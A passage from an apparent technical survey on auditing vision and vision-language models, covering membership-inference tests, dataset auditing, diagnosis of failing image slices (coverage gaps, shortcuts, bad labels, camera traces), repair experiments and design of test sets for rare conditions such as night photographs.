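| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | MedTrinity | MedTrinity | 80.1 | 14.5 | 77.8 |
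| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | FashionGen | FashionGen | 92.7 | 66.8 | 90.9 |

In the first two rows, members and non-members come from different medical collections, so the problem of mismatched sets clearly applies. Because GradAudit chooses its slices by comparing the two groups, it could learn to tell the collections apart. In the other five rows, both groups come from the same dataset. COCO's training and test images are well matched, since the image-only classifier of Zhu, Li and colleagues could not separate them. The 87.2% for BLIP-ITM is therefore much better evidence of a real trace of training than the earlier results on mismatched sets. But even on BLIP-ITM, GradAudit misses half of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, and on MiniGPT-v2 it misses almost four in five.

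GradAudit also depends on having the right caption. Zhu, Tang and colleagues shuffled the captions of BLIP-ITM's training images, so that the model had seen each image and each caption but not together. GradAudit separated the true pairs from the shuffled ones with an AUC of 85.5%, but its AUC for separating the shuffled pairs from entirely new ones was only 61.0%. If a developer trained a model on a night dataset with rewritten captions, an auditor using the original captions might conclude that the images were not used in training.

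### Testing whole datasets

Averaging the scores of many images can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, and a test has an AUC of 55% on single images. If the test instead averages the independent scores of 100 images at a time, the gap between members and non-members grows tenfold relative to the spread of the averaged scores, and the AUC rises to about 90%. Zhu, Li and colleagues also found marked improvements when they tested groups of images on LLaVA-OneVision.

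Some of their improvement may be luck. If they drew all the groups from the same 300 members and 300 non-members, averaging would also amplify any chance difference between the two pools. A difference of one standard error, which is ordinary, would give an AUC of about 72% for groups of 100, even if the model had trained on neither pool. Averaging amplifies differences in style too. To avoid this, the owner of a night dataset could publish a random half of the images and keep the rest secret as matching non-members for later tests.

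Researchers developed many whole-dataset tests for smaller models before turning to vision-language models. *SoK: Dataset Copyright Auditing in Machine Learning Systems* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 27 papers, almost all about images and most about auditing classifiers. The review is now mainly useful as history. It distinguishes tests that leave the dataset unchanged from "intrusive" ones, in which the owner adds marks to the dataset before publishing it. For example, an owner can add a small patch to some pictures and give them all the same label. A model trained on them will tend to give that label to any picture with the patch.

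In a comparison on CIFAR-10, tests detected planted marks with up to 96.9% accuracy. The best test on unchanged data reached 82.4% by measuring how far each image lies from the boundary between the model's classes. That is much better than the near-chance results on large vision-language models, but the CIFAR-10 networks were small and had trained on each image about 100 times. The most detectable marks reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 91.1% to 83.4%.

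Planted marks would suit someone about to publish a night dataset, but they don't work for datasets that are already public. They also show little about how much of a dataset the developer used, because detection was nearly as accurate when 1% of the training images were marked as when 10% were.

### From membership to coverage

To learn about coverage, an auditor could test a sample from a known night dataset and estimate what share of it the model had seen. If the test flags a share r of the sample, the auditor can correct for its mistakes in the same way as for a classifier that sorts a generator's pictures into day and night. The estimated share of members is

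p = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Take GradAudit's rates on MiniGPT-v2, 21.5% and 5%. If it flags 83 of 1,000 night photographs, the estimate is (8.3 − 5) / (21.5 − 5) = 20%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

This estimate assumes that the rates are the same on night photographs as on the images used to set the threshold. If the false-positive rate on night photographs were 10%, the formula would give about 30% even if the model had seen none of them. None of the three works on vision-language models tested a night dataset. To measure these rates at night, an auditor would need some night photographs known to be in the training data and others known not to be. The first kind is especially hard to get when the training data is secret.

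Zhu, Tang and colleagues made a similar estimate for 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films. GradAudit estimated that 55.8% of them were in the training data for MiniGPT-v2, 88.1% for Qwen2-VL and 91.3% for LLaVA-Med. The baseline was the same frames with the wrong captions, because no examples were confirmed to be absent from the training data. But a good model should fit the right caption better than a wrong one even for a frame it has never seen, so the higher figures for the two newer models could reflect better understanding of pictures as well as more exposure to the films.

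Even an accurate estimate of the share of a dataset used in training would only partly show how well the training data covers a type of image. If a model was trained on 20% of a dataset of 20,000 night photographs, its training data contained at least 4,000 night images. That rules out a complete absence of night images, but 4,000 could be a large part of a narrow detector's training data or a negligible part of a web crawl.

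A low estimate is even harder to interpret, because a model can learn from an image without leaving a detectable trace. All four models that Zhu, Li and colleagues tested had trained on COCO, yet the tests could hardly detect this. At its measured rates on MiniGPT-v2, GradAudit is only 1.2 times as likely to leave an image unflagged when the image was not used in training as when it was. Developers can also hide traces. Duarte and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer "Copyrighted Content" when shown frames from *Moana*, and it then gave this answer for 62.5% of the neutral frames from *The Lion King*.

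A model may also have trained on images similar to the ones being tested. For example, it may have learned about foxes at night from other infrared photographs, perhaps from the same cameras. The test may then wrongly flag the auditor's pictures as training data, though the training may still have covered such scenes. If the test correctly reports that the pictures were not used, the model may still have trained on many other night images, and an auditor can't run a membership test on images that only the developer has.

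## Telling a gap in the training data from other causes of failure

To tell whether a model's failures come from missing training data, a tester has to find what the failing images have in common and then rule out other explanations.

### Finding a pattern in a pile of errors

Most methods for finding failing slices date from before 2025. Many of them turn each test image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together, and then look for clusters of errors. Spotlight, an early example, searches the network's internal representation for the region with the highest average loss (a measure of how wrong the answers are). The region must contain a minimum share of the test images, because otherwise the search would pick out only the single worst image. The tester then looks at the images in the region and tries to describe them.

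Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, point out a weakness of using the network's own representation. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few rare examples in it, and may then represent similar test images quite differently. They use CLIP's embeddings instead. Their main example is a classifier that labels faces as old or young, and the method has six steps:

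1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on, and record which answers are right.
2. Convert each image to its CLIP embedding v, scaled to length 1.
3. For each class, train a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It gives each image a score w·v + b, which is negative if it predicts a wrong answer.
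4. Sort the images by score. The vector w is at right angles to the boundary, and the images furthest in the negative direction are the most typical failures.
5. Check how well the scores predict errors on images that the support vector machine did not train on. If they do hardly better than chance, the errors have no simple pattern.
6. Write a general caption r, such as "a photo of a person", and many specific captions c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". Embed them with CLIP, compute ĉ = (c − r)/‖c − r‖ for each specific caption, and choose the ones with the lowest w·ĉ to describe the failures.

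Jain and colleagues first tried this on a planted shortcut. They selected training images so that most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset, but 89% of the images that the method flagged as failures. They then tried it on missing coverage, using the twenty broad classes of CIFAR-100, each with five subclasses. In each broad class, they removed most of the training images of one subclass, such as the beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption for the reduced subclass ranked first as a description of the failures in 80% of the broad classes, and in the top two in 95%.

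The method gave the same kind of answer in both experiments, although the causes were different. An auditor can tell from the caption "old woman" which faces the model is likely to get wrong, but not whether the model saw too few old women in training or learned to judge age by sex.

In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues start from a long list of sentences about visual conditions. They split the test images into easy and hard ones, using the model's confidence if there are no labels, and group each set into clusters of similar CLIP embeddings. They pair each hard cluster with the most similar easy one, choose sentences that fit the hard cluster but not the easy one, and combine the chosen sentences from all the hard clusters. A sentence counts as correct if the model's average performance on the images it describes is below the overall average by more than a set margin.

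Csurka and colleagues tested a model trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes from mostly German cities. On street scenes from India, when they chose the sentences that best fitted each hard cluster, only 2% of those sentences described a failure, compared with 22% to 38% when they used the easy clusters for contrast. Across the street scenes in general, the sentences pointed to rain and fog, and also to tunnels, mud and reflections, which they describe as unseen during training. They could say this only because they knew what was in Cityscapes. Splitting the images by confidence also misplaces confident mistakes among the easy images, and a model trained on wrong labels may make such mistakes.

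Photographs also tend to change in several ways at once, as when a forest camera switches to infrared at night. With computer-generated images, a tester can change one thing at a time. One experiment in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) used simple generated scenes with three objects and varied the light, background, camera angle, material and occlusion (how much one object hides another). The model had to outline the objects, and its errors depended most on how complex the background was.

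This only works if the generator changes nothing else. Sarkar also built a faulty generator that made objects 30% larger in a "rough" style and 21% smaller in a "sketchy" one. The audit then overstated the effect of style and understated the effect of size. An image generator asked for a night version of a wildlife photograph might also change the animal's pose or size, and the tester could attribute the resulting errors to the darkness.

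### Rival causes of a failing slice

The table lists six possible causes of a failing slice, with examples from the animal detector where possible. The last cause applies only to models that take text as input, such as vision-language models.

| Cause | What it predicts | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Accuracy falls as test images become less like anything in the training data | Retrain with correctly labelled images of the slice, and compare with adding as many other images |
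| Shortcut | Errors go one way, such as "animal" for every dark frame | Change only the suspected feature, and check whether errors occur where it and the right answer disagree |
| Bad labels | Confident errors that match the annotators' mistakes | Correct the training labels without adding images |
| Architecture or resolution | Small or distant animals cause errors by day as well | Enlarge the animal in the picture, or train a different network on the same data |
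| Information absent from the image | People and other models fail on the same pictures | Have people label the pictures exactly as the model receives them |
| Wording of the question | Answers change when the question does | Keep the picture and reword the question |

An auditor with only black-box access can enlarge an animal, change a background, reword a question or ask people to label the pictures. Correcting the training labels or adding training images requires retraining the model. So the auditor can rule out several other causes of failure but will struggle to tell missing images from wrong labels. The distinction matters because wrong labels, not missing images, created the blind spots in Plumb and colleagues' toy images.

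Labels in the test set can be wrong too. If an annotator overlooked a fox and marked a night frame as empty, a detector that finds the fox is scored as wrong. The tester should check the labels of the failing images before looking for any other cause.

The wording of a question can cause errors that look like blind spots. "Which animal is in this picture?" implies that there is one, so a vision-language model may name an animal in a frame without one. If the model answers correctly when asked whether there is an animal, the wording caused the error. A model that can't make out what is in the frame should do badly however the question is worded.

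Several causes can contribute to one gap, and it is sometimes possible to estimate their shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the animal detector is right on 95% of day frames and 62% of night frames. People can't make out anything in 40% of the night frames, and half of those contain an animal. If the detector did as well on the readable night frames as by day, and guessed on the others, its accuracy at night would be

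0.60 · 95% + 0.40 · 50% = 77%.

Lost information would then explain 18 of the 33 points between day and night, leaving 15 for the other causes. This estimate is rough because a network can use differences in brightness too faint for people to see.

### Sarkar's coverage and shortcut tests

Sarkar tries to distinguish missing coverage from shortcuts with a pair of tests. The coverage test checks whether the model does much worse on values of a factor that were rare or absent in training, such as certain orientations of an object. The shortcut test applies to "nuisance" factors, which should not affect the answer. It uses analysis of variance, which groups the images by the value of one factor and computes

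F = (variation between the groups' average losses) / (variation in loss within the groups).

F is close to 1 if the factor has no effect. If F is significantly higher than 1 after correcting for testing several factors, the shortcut test is positive.

An outside auditor can't use the coverage test to discover gaps in a closed model's training data, because the test requires knowing which values were rare in that data. It can only show that a known gap hurts the model's performance.

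Sarkar planted both a coverage gap and a shortcut in dSprites, a set of simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. The model had to name the shape. The 30,000 training images showed only a few of the 40 possible orientations, and each shape always appeared in its own range of horizontal positions. On a balanced test set, the F-statistic was 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position, both significant. Performance dropped most on the unseen orientations, so Sarkar classified orientation as a coverage gap and horizontal position as a shortcut.

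The planted shortcut had a surprisingly small F, lower than the 5.8 for shape size, where Sarkar had planted nothing. The test's design may explain this. If every shape appears equally often in every position, a model that ignores shape and answers "square" on the left, "ellipse" in the middle and "heart" on the right is wrong on two-thirds of the images in each position. Its average loss is then about the same in all three positions, and F stays near 1 although the model relies only on position. A more sensitive test would compare images that pair shape and position as in the training data, on which this model would score 100%, with images that don't, on which it would score 0%. Sarkar acknowledges that the analysis tests one factor at a time and may need extending when factors interact.

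The test can also be positive when there is no shortcut. For example, size may be significant because small shapes are harder to recognise. Under Sarkar's written rule, size and vertical position should count as shortcuts because both are nuisance factors with significant results, but Sarkar's results table gives no cause for either.

#### The rule that coverage comes first

When both tests are positive for the same factor, Sarkar classifies it as a coverage gap and repairs the coverage first. This makes practical sense because a model that fails on unseen orientations has a higher loss there, so the shortcut test will usually be positive even without a shortcut. Sarkar also recommends repeating the audit after each repair, which could reveal any remaining shortcut.

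The rule is harder to defend as a diagnosis, because a shortcut can also make the coverage test positive. Suppose only 1% of a detector's training frames were taken at night, and nearly all of those contain an animal. The detector learns to label dark frames "animal" and fails on empty night frames. This counts as a coverage gap under Sarkar's rule, because night frames were rare in training and the detector does worse on them.

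The prescribed repair could then make the failure worse. Sarkar generates varied images of the rare condition while drawing all other factors from the training distribution. If nearly all the new night frames also contain an animal, training on them reinforces the detector's shortcut. Testing night frames with and without animals separately would reveal the misdiagnosis before anyone generated new images.

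Sarkar's classification includes only two causes of failure, coverage gaps and shortcuts, though Sarkar calls it exhaustive. A failure on a night frame too noisy to read would be classified as one or the other. The rule gives a reasonable order in which to try repairs, but it doesn't establish why the model failed.

#### The two repairs

Sarkar repairs a coverage gap by adding varied images of the missing values. Sarkar repairs a shortcut by generating pairs of images that differ only in the suspected feature, and penalizing the network during training if it represents the two images differently. In the dSprites experiment, the repair used 500 pairs and 2,000 images with varied orientations. The table shows the results in percent. For the scenes with three objects, the measure is mean intersection over union, which is 100 if the model outlines everything perfectly.

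| Added training images | dSprites, accuracy | Scenes, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 94.8 |
| Targeted images, with the penalty | 75.1 | 99.8 |
| Targeted images, without the penalty | 79.0 | 99.95 |
| Random balanced images | 82.4 | 100.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 85.1 | 100.0 |

Domain randomisation, which varies the nuisance factors widely at random, did better than the targeted images in both experiments, as did random balanced images. Sarkar treats these two as ideal references because they draw on the full balanced range of images. That is fair for a developer who can't get balanced data, but anyone with a generator that can vary every factor could use it to make balanced images.

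The penalty for shortcuts lowered performance in both experiments. In the scenes, it reduced F for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8, but F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the network switched to relying on other incidental features. Another possible reason is that F divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. The repaired model made hardly any errors, so the variation within groups may have become so small that even a trivial effect of camera angle would give a large F.

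### Failures that follow the camera

A tester can also find a real gap in coverage and describe it wrongly. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 networks that turn pictures into embeddings, including versions of CLIP. They trained simple classifiers to predict from an embedding how the picture was taken or processed. For some models trained on images and text, the classifiers distinguished six levels of JPEG compression with over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 17%.

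Camera makers were harder to identify, but the embeddings also contained some information about them. Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each photograph so that the classifiers could not infer the maker from the subject. With nine makers to choose from, guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifiers were right more than 20% of the time for every model trained on images and text, and more than 30% for some.

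These traces can strongly affect what a model recognises. Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar embeddings, and varied which training pictures shared the test picture's compression or other processing. Sharing these traces made the labels more accurate when the training pictures were of the right class, and less accurate when they were of the wrong ones. The experiments used artificially created patterns, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. But it could easily happen in wildlife data if one park uses old cameras and another uses new ones.

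Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector is right on these shares of its test frames:

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 94% | 70% |
| Night | 90% | 66% |

Darkness lowers the score by 4 points and the new camera lowers it by 24. If the test set contained only day frames from the old camera and night frames from the new one, the tester would see a drop from 94% to 66% and might blame the darkness for all 28 points. Adding night frames from the old camera to the training data would then help little. To avoid this mistake, the tester needs day and night frames from both cameras. Ramos and colleagues did something similar by photographing 730 scenes twice under identical conditions, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera.

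CLIP-based methods for describing failures may also miss the role of the camera. If a failure direction separates old cameras from new ones, but the list of captions mentions only animals and weather, the method will return the best fit among those captions. Among the models Ramos and colleagues tested, those trained on images and text retained the most traces. Their experiments suggest that this is because pretraining lacked strong augmentation. The sensitivity would then come from how the models were trained, not from missing pictures.

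### A weakness shared by 200 networks

Models trained on different data can fail in the same way. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team compared people with more than 200 networks that differed in design and training. Their study appeared in the journal *iScience*, and the German news agency dpa-AFX summarised it in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"). The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, others showed only a texture such as fur, and others were filled with many small objects, which preserved details but destroyed the overall outline. No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

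In another experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily. Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Networks trained on images and text were more like people overall, but dpa-AFX reports that they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

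Such a widespread weakness is unlikely to come from a gap peculiar to one dataset. An auditor who found that a company's model could not recognise a cat made of crosses would learn almost nothing about the company's data, because other models fail on it too. In terms of Bayes' rule, P(failure | no gap) is high. Failures are more informative when comparable models succeed on the same pictures, so auditors should test several other models as well.

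However, the shared weakness could come from a gap common to all the datasets. Photograph collections contain very few outlines filled with crosses, and Udandarao and colleagues found that web datasets tend to lack the same things. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) supports this possibility. It tested over 1,000 networks on objects with fragmented outlines, and none matched human performance. But networks trained on more data, or on fragmented images, tended more strongly to join the fragments into a whole. Those trained on fragmented images got worse at recognising ordinary colour pictures.

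How a network learns from its images also matters. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training schedule modelled on the development of human sight. The test pictures were scenes whose elements together formed a shape. A standard ResNet-50 recognised the shape in 8.71% of cases, while one trained on ImageNet with the new schedule recognised it in 36.21%. GPT-4o, a much larger closed model, recognised it in 15.17%. A network can therefore learn much more about shape from ImageNet than a standard one does.

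The usual explanation for the weakness is that networks rely on texture, such as fur, instead of shape. This would be a shortcut, because fur and a cat's outline nearly always occur together in photographs. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD reports that its researchers and colleagues in Trento found conceptual and methodological flaws in the 2019 experiment behind this idea. The title of *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) indicates that networks also differ from one another more than the shared weakness suggests. The cause therefore remains unsettled, even though researchers have far more access to most of these networks than an outside auditor has to a closed one.

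### Repair as a test

If missing images caused a failure, adding such images to the training data should fix it. Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, tested such a repair on ImageNet. They chose 160 classes on which 20 otherwise accurate models did badly, and collected pictures in these classes that their model misclassified. They used 1,031 of these pictures to search for similar training images, and kept another 719 to check whether the repair worked on new pictures.

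Singla and colleagues found the additional images by searching Flickr for the class names. This returned about 950,000 images with unreliable labels, from which they removed any that were too similar to the test images. They then selected the images closest to the 1,031 errors, measuring similarity with DINO, a network that learned from images without labels. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, after adding these images, a random selection or the whole pool.

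| Added images | The 719 held-out errors | ImageNet, 160 hard classes | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 62.9 | 76.5 |
| Random selection from the same classes | 20.2 | 63.9 | 76.4 |
| The whole pool | 23.1 | 49.2 | 75.1 |
| Images similar to the errors | 29.6 | 64.6 | 76.5 |

Adding the whole pool lowered accuracy on the hard classes by 13.67 percentage points. Accuracy on all 1,000 classes fell by only 1.4 points, so the damage was mostly confined to the classes with new images. Singla and colleagues attribute the drop to the unreliable labels. A repair can therefore fail even if coverage was the problem, because the new images introduce other problems.

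The rise from 0% to 29.6% exaggerates how much the similar images helped. The model started at 0% because Singla and colleagues had selected pictures it got wrong, and retraining on the same data from a different random starting point would probably fix some of them too. It is fairer to compare the similar images, which fixed about 213 of the 719 errors, with the randomly selected images, which fixed about 145, a difference of 9.45 percentage points.

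Even this difference may not be entirely due to coverage. A picture found by searching for a bird species is more likely to show that species if it also looks like a known picture of it, so the similar images may have had more accurate labels than the random ones. To separate the two effects, someone would have to check the labels of both selections by hand.

Random images worked better than targeted ones in Sarkar's experiments but worse in those of Singla and colleagues. This is probably because Sarkar's random images were balanced and had perfect labels, whereas Singla and colleagues' had whatever lighting, poses and mistakes were common on Flickr. The result of a repair test therefore depends on the quality of both the comparison images and the targeted ones.

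Searching for similar images may work poorly for night frames. Singla and colleagues checked how often the nearest neighbours of a picture showed the same kind of object, and how often they shared its setting, such as snow, night or indoors. The networks matched the object much more often than the setting, though DINO did best on both. A search starting from a fox at night could return many foxes by day. A developer who added those to the training data and saw no improvement at night might wrongly conclude that coverage was not the problem.

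If adding images fixes a failure, that is evidence that the training data lacked such images, but not proof, because the same images can fix other problems. Correctly labelled night frames can outweigh mislabelled ones, and empty night frames can stop a model from treating darkness as a sign of an animal. In the earlier invented example, a detector that failed at night had a 57% chance of having had no night images in its training data. Suppose that adding night images fixes 90% of the detectors that lacked them and 40% of those that failed for other reasons. By Bayes' rule, a successful fix then multiplies the odds that the detector lacked night images by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which raises the probability to 75%.

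A developer can learn more from the test by repairing copies of the model in different ways. One copy could get new night frames, another the same number of new day frames, and a third only corrected labels for the night frames it already had. If only the new night frames help, bad labels and a general shortage of data become less likely explanations. To check for a shortcut, the developer could add night frames with the same share of animals as the existing ones, so that the new frames do not weaken the link between darkness and "animal".

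An outside auditor needs at least permission to fine-tune the model for any of this. Without it, the auditor could train a shadow model with the suspected gap and see whether it fails in the same way. Jain and colleagues deliberately created a gap by removing the beavers, then repaired it. Adding images chosen by their method improved accuracy on the reduced subclasses more than adding random images did. But an experiment on a shadow model shows only that a gap could cause the failure, and the closed model may fail for a different reason.

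## Building a test set from rarely photographed conditions

An auditor who can't retrain a closed model can still test it on a condition that was probably rare in its training data. A careful test has six steps:

1. Before testing any model, write down which condition is probably rare in the training data, and why.
2. Collect matched images that differ only in that condition, such as day and night frames of the same species from the same cameras.
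3. Label the images, if possible from something other than the difficult picture itself, and set aside those that nobody can label.
4. Measure how well people do on the same images.
5. Keep the images out of future training data.
6. Report the gap between the two conditions with its margin of error.

The first step guards against finding gaps by luck. If an auditor tests twenty conditions that make no difference to the model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gap. Choosing images because a model fails on them can also bias a test. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) rendered each object in 180 random rotations, then selected some that the network EfficientNet recognised and some that it didn't. Because this could bias the comparison against networks, the study also compared people and networks separately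 on the rotations that EfficientNet had recognised.

### Judging rarity when the training data is secret

An auditor can start with open datasets. For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2021) collected about 21,000 photographs of ten familiar kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships, and had workers record the time of day, weather and location. The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels, ran them on ImageNet, and found that darkness and bad weather were severely under-represented. But the time-of-day classifier agreed with people on only 74% of a sample of ImageNet pictures. Errors like these can greatly inflate the count of a rare condition.

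A setting can also be rare in one dataset because of how its makers chose the classes. Kattakinda and Feizi give the example of planes on water. ImageNet's two aeroplane classes are airliners and warplanes, so it has few or no pictures of planes on water, although seaplanes are not that uncommon and a web crawl may have plenty of such pictures.

Captions can help identify the regions a dataset's images come from. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) uses them to profile image-caption datasets by country. This method will miss many pictures because captions often omit the location.

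Image metadata is another source. Many cameras store the time, the exposure settings and sometimes the location in the image file, so an auditor could count how many photographs in a public collection were taken after 10 p.m. But many websites remove this information, and camera clocks are often wrong. The time is a poor guide to darkness, because a picture taken at 10 p.m. may show a brightly lit kitchen, or a field in Norway in June, when it is still light. Long exposures suggest low light, but they can make a night scene look bright.

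Photographers' habits may be the easiest evidence to use for working out which conditions are rarely photographed. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would crouch behind a television to photograph it. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) notes that collections from sites like Flickr consist of pictures people wanted to share, which makes many backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions rare. But habits differ from one subject to another. Searches for objects "at night" gave FOCUS 180 usable pictures of frogs and only 56 of dogs. Doorbell and forest cameras also record without a photographer choosing the shot, so a developer with access to such footage may have millions of night images.

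Images of a condition may not look unfamiliar to a model even if the condition is rare. Kattakinda and Feizi used a network's internal activity to flag pictures unlike those in ImageNet, with a threshold that flags 5% of ImageNet's own test pictures. The method flagged 90% of the ships indoors, compared with 57% to 64% of ships in other places. But it flagged only 27.5% of the birds indoors, the lowest figure for birds in any location, although they give "bird indoors" as an example of an uncommon setting.

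### Matching the images

To control viewpoint and setting, Barbu and colleagues had workers photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app chose at random which of four rooms each worker should use, how to turn the object, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, of which 50,000 passed the checks. In 23% of cases, workers had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object.

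Six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes. One of them, ResNet-152, correctly classified 29% of the ObjectNet pictures. Barbu and colleagues found that its accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

These gaps are probably exaggerated, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the shared classes contain 18,574 images, or about 41 per class in each of the four rooms. With so few images, the best room would beat the worst by more than 10 points on average even if the room made no difference. It would have been safer to decide before the test which rooms to compare for each object.

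*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) also objects that many of the pictures are cluttered scenes with several objects, so a model that names the table under a teapot is counted as wrong. ObjectNet therefore differs from ImageNet in clutter, cameras, homes and photographers' skill, as well as in viewpoint. A better comparison for a teapot on its side would be the same teapot upright on the same table.

More recent models do much better on ObjectNet. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports a top score of 91.25, from a version of MetaCLIP (a CLIP-type model) that scored 95.75 on ImageNet. A version without the paper's additional training method scored 82.11 on ObjectNet and 89.33 on ImageNet, so the method narrowed the gap between the two datasets from about 7 points to 4.5. All these scores use a measure called mRecall, so they can't be compared directly with the 29% from 2019.

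FOCUS is less well matched because its pictures come from web searches. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on pictures with an uncommon time of day (night), weather (rain, snow or fog) or location.

| Model | Time of day | Weather | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

Night had less effect than weather or location on all eight models that Kattakinda and Feizi tested, and some models seemed to do better at night on certain objects. Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that this is because most of the bad weather occurs in day pictures and lowers daytime accuracy. That would require bad weather to affect a larger share of day pictures, but over the whole dataset the share was about 7% for the pictures that count as uncommon because of the night and 5% for the rest. Uncommon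 locations made up 21% of the first group and 27% of the rest, which may hide about one point of the drop in accuracy at night.

How the pictures were found probably matters more. A search for "dog at night" mostly returns pictures in which the person posting thought the dog was visible, whereas a forest camera also records frames that nobody would post.

### Labels and human performance

A tester who labels a dark picture by looking at it may make the same mistakes as the model. ObjectNet avoids this because its workers knew what each object was before they photographed it. For wildlife, a heat-sensitive camera beside the ordinary one could show whether an animal was there. If there is no independent evidence of what the pictures show, the tester should report how many frames nobody could label, because dropping them without comment makes night images seem easier than they are. Barbu and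 colleagues told ObjectNet's checkers to reject only clear violations, to avoid favouring objects that are easy for humans to recognise.

Labels can also be unsuitable for some groups of images, as in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items in homes around the world. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) reports that it has 38,479 images from 63 countries, with household incomes from $26.90 to $19,671 a month. Its labels often describe what an item is for. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds a second label with the object's usual name. Without that second label, a model that correctly answers "straw mat" is marked wrong, and if poorer homes have more such items, part of the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes comes from the labels.

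Testers can check by hand for other differences between pictures from different homes. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical pictures of the same class and noted differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden. If pictures from poorer homes more often show an object partly hidden, a tester can compare homes using only the pictures in which it is fully visible.

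*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street and found that their accuracy differed between countries. Better models have not removed the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a score for predicting how well models will do on unfamiliar data without using that data. Models with better scores were more accurate on homes at all income levels tested, but they gained more percentage points on higher-income homes. This test used 1,600 images from homes with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month, so it left out the poorest and richest homes in the full Dollar Street collection, where the difference may be larger.

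*GeoDE* (2023) describes another test set of images from six world regions. Its makers chose objects likely to look different around the world, such as stoves, and left out wild animals that don't live in every region, such as camels. This is a good way to find regional blind spots, but the average gap between regions will probably be larger on these objects than on household objects in general.

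People's accuracy on the same images helps show how much of a gap is due to lost detail, but the comparison is fair only if people and models answer the same question. On ObjectNet, seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary test, but they had to say which objects were in the scene, whereas ResNet-152's 29% counts only its first answer.

### Real, simulated and generated images

| Kind of image | What the tester controls | What can go wrong |
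|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | The choice of place, object and camera | Weather, pose and background change along with the light |
| Simulated scenes | Every object, light and camera position | Surfaces look too clean, sensor noise is missing, and objects don't fit their backgrounds |
| Pictures from an image generator | The text prompt, and sometimes an original photograph to alter | The object changes too, or the generator makes the night look like a film poster |

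Simulation is most useful for changing one thing at a time. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes about 27,540 images made by rotating detailed 3D models of objects and placing them on photographs. The researchers chose objects that were easy to classify when upright, so that failures on the rotated versions would be due to the rotation. *Objaverse* renders each object from twelve random directions, and in its tests accuracy dropped sharply when objects were viewed from unusual directions.

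A plain background removes clutter, but it also removes the context that a model would normally have. Night scenes are harder to simulate than rotations, because lowering the brightness of a day picture does not add headlights, a camera flash or the grain of an infrared sensor. A good score on darkened day pictures is weak evidence of how a model will do at night, and the same caution applies to generated night pictures.

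Simulation also lets a tester measure how far each test image is from the nearest training image. Ding (2026) used this in *Beyond the Training Cameras* to test probes, which are simple predictors that read information from a model's internal features. The probes had to predict the direction from which a camera was viewing two spheres. The renderer kept the centres of the spheres at the same two points in every picture, so their positions gave no information about the camera's direction.

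Ding trained the probes on pictures from cameras on six circles and tested them on pictures from cameras on four ellipses. A test view counted as within coverage if its distance to the nearest training camera was less than 0.25 times the distance between the spheres, and as outside coverage if it was at least 0.5 times that distance. For comparison, Ding gave a small network only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. The table shows the average error in degrees, where guessing gives 90.

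| Source of the features | Within coverage | Outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 |
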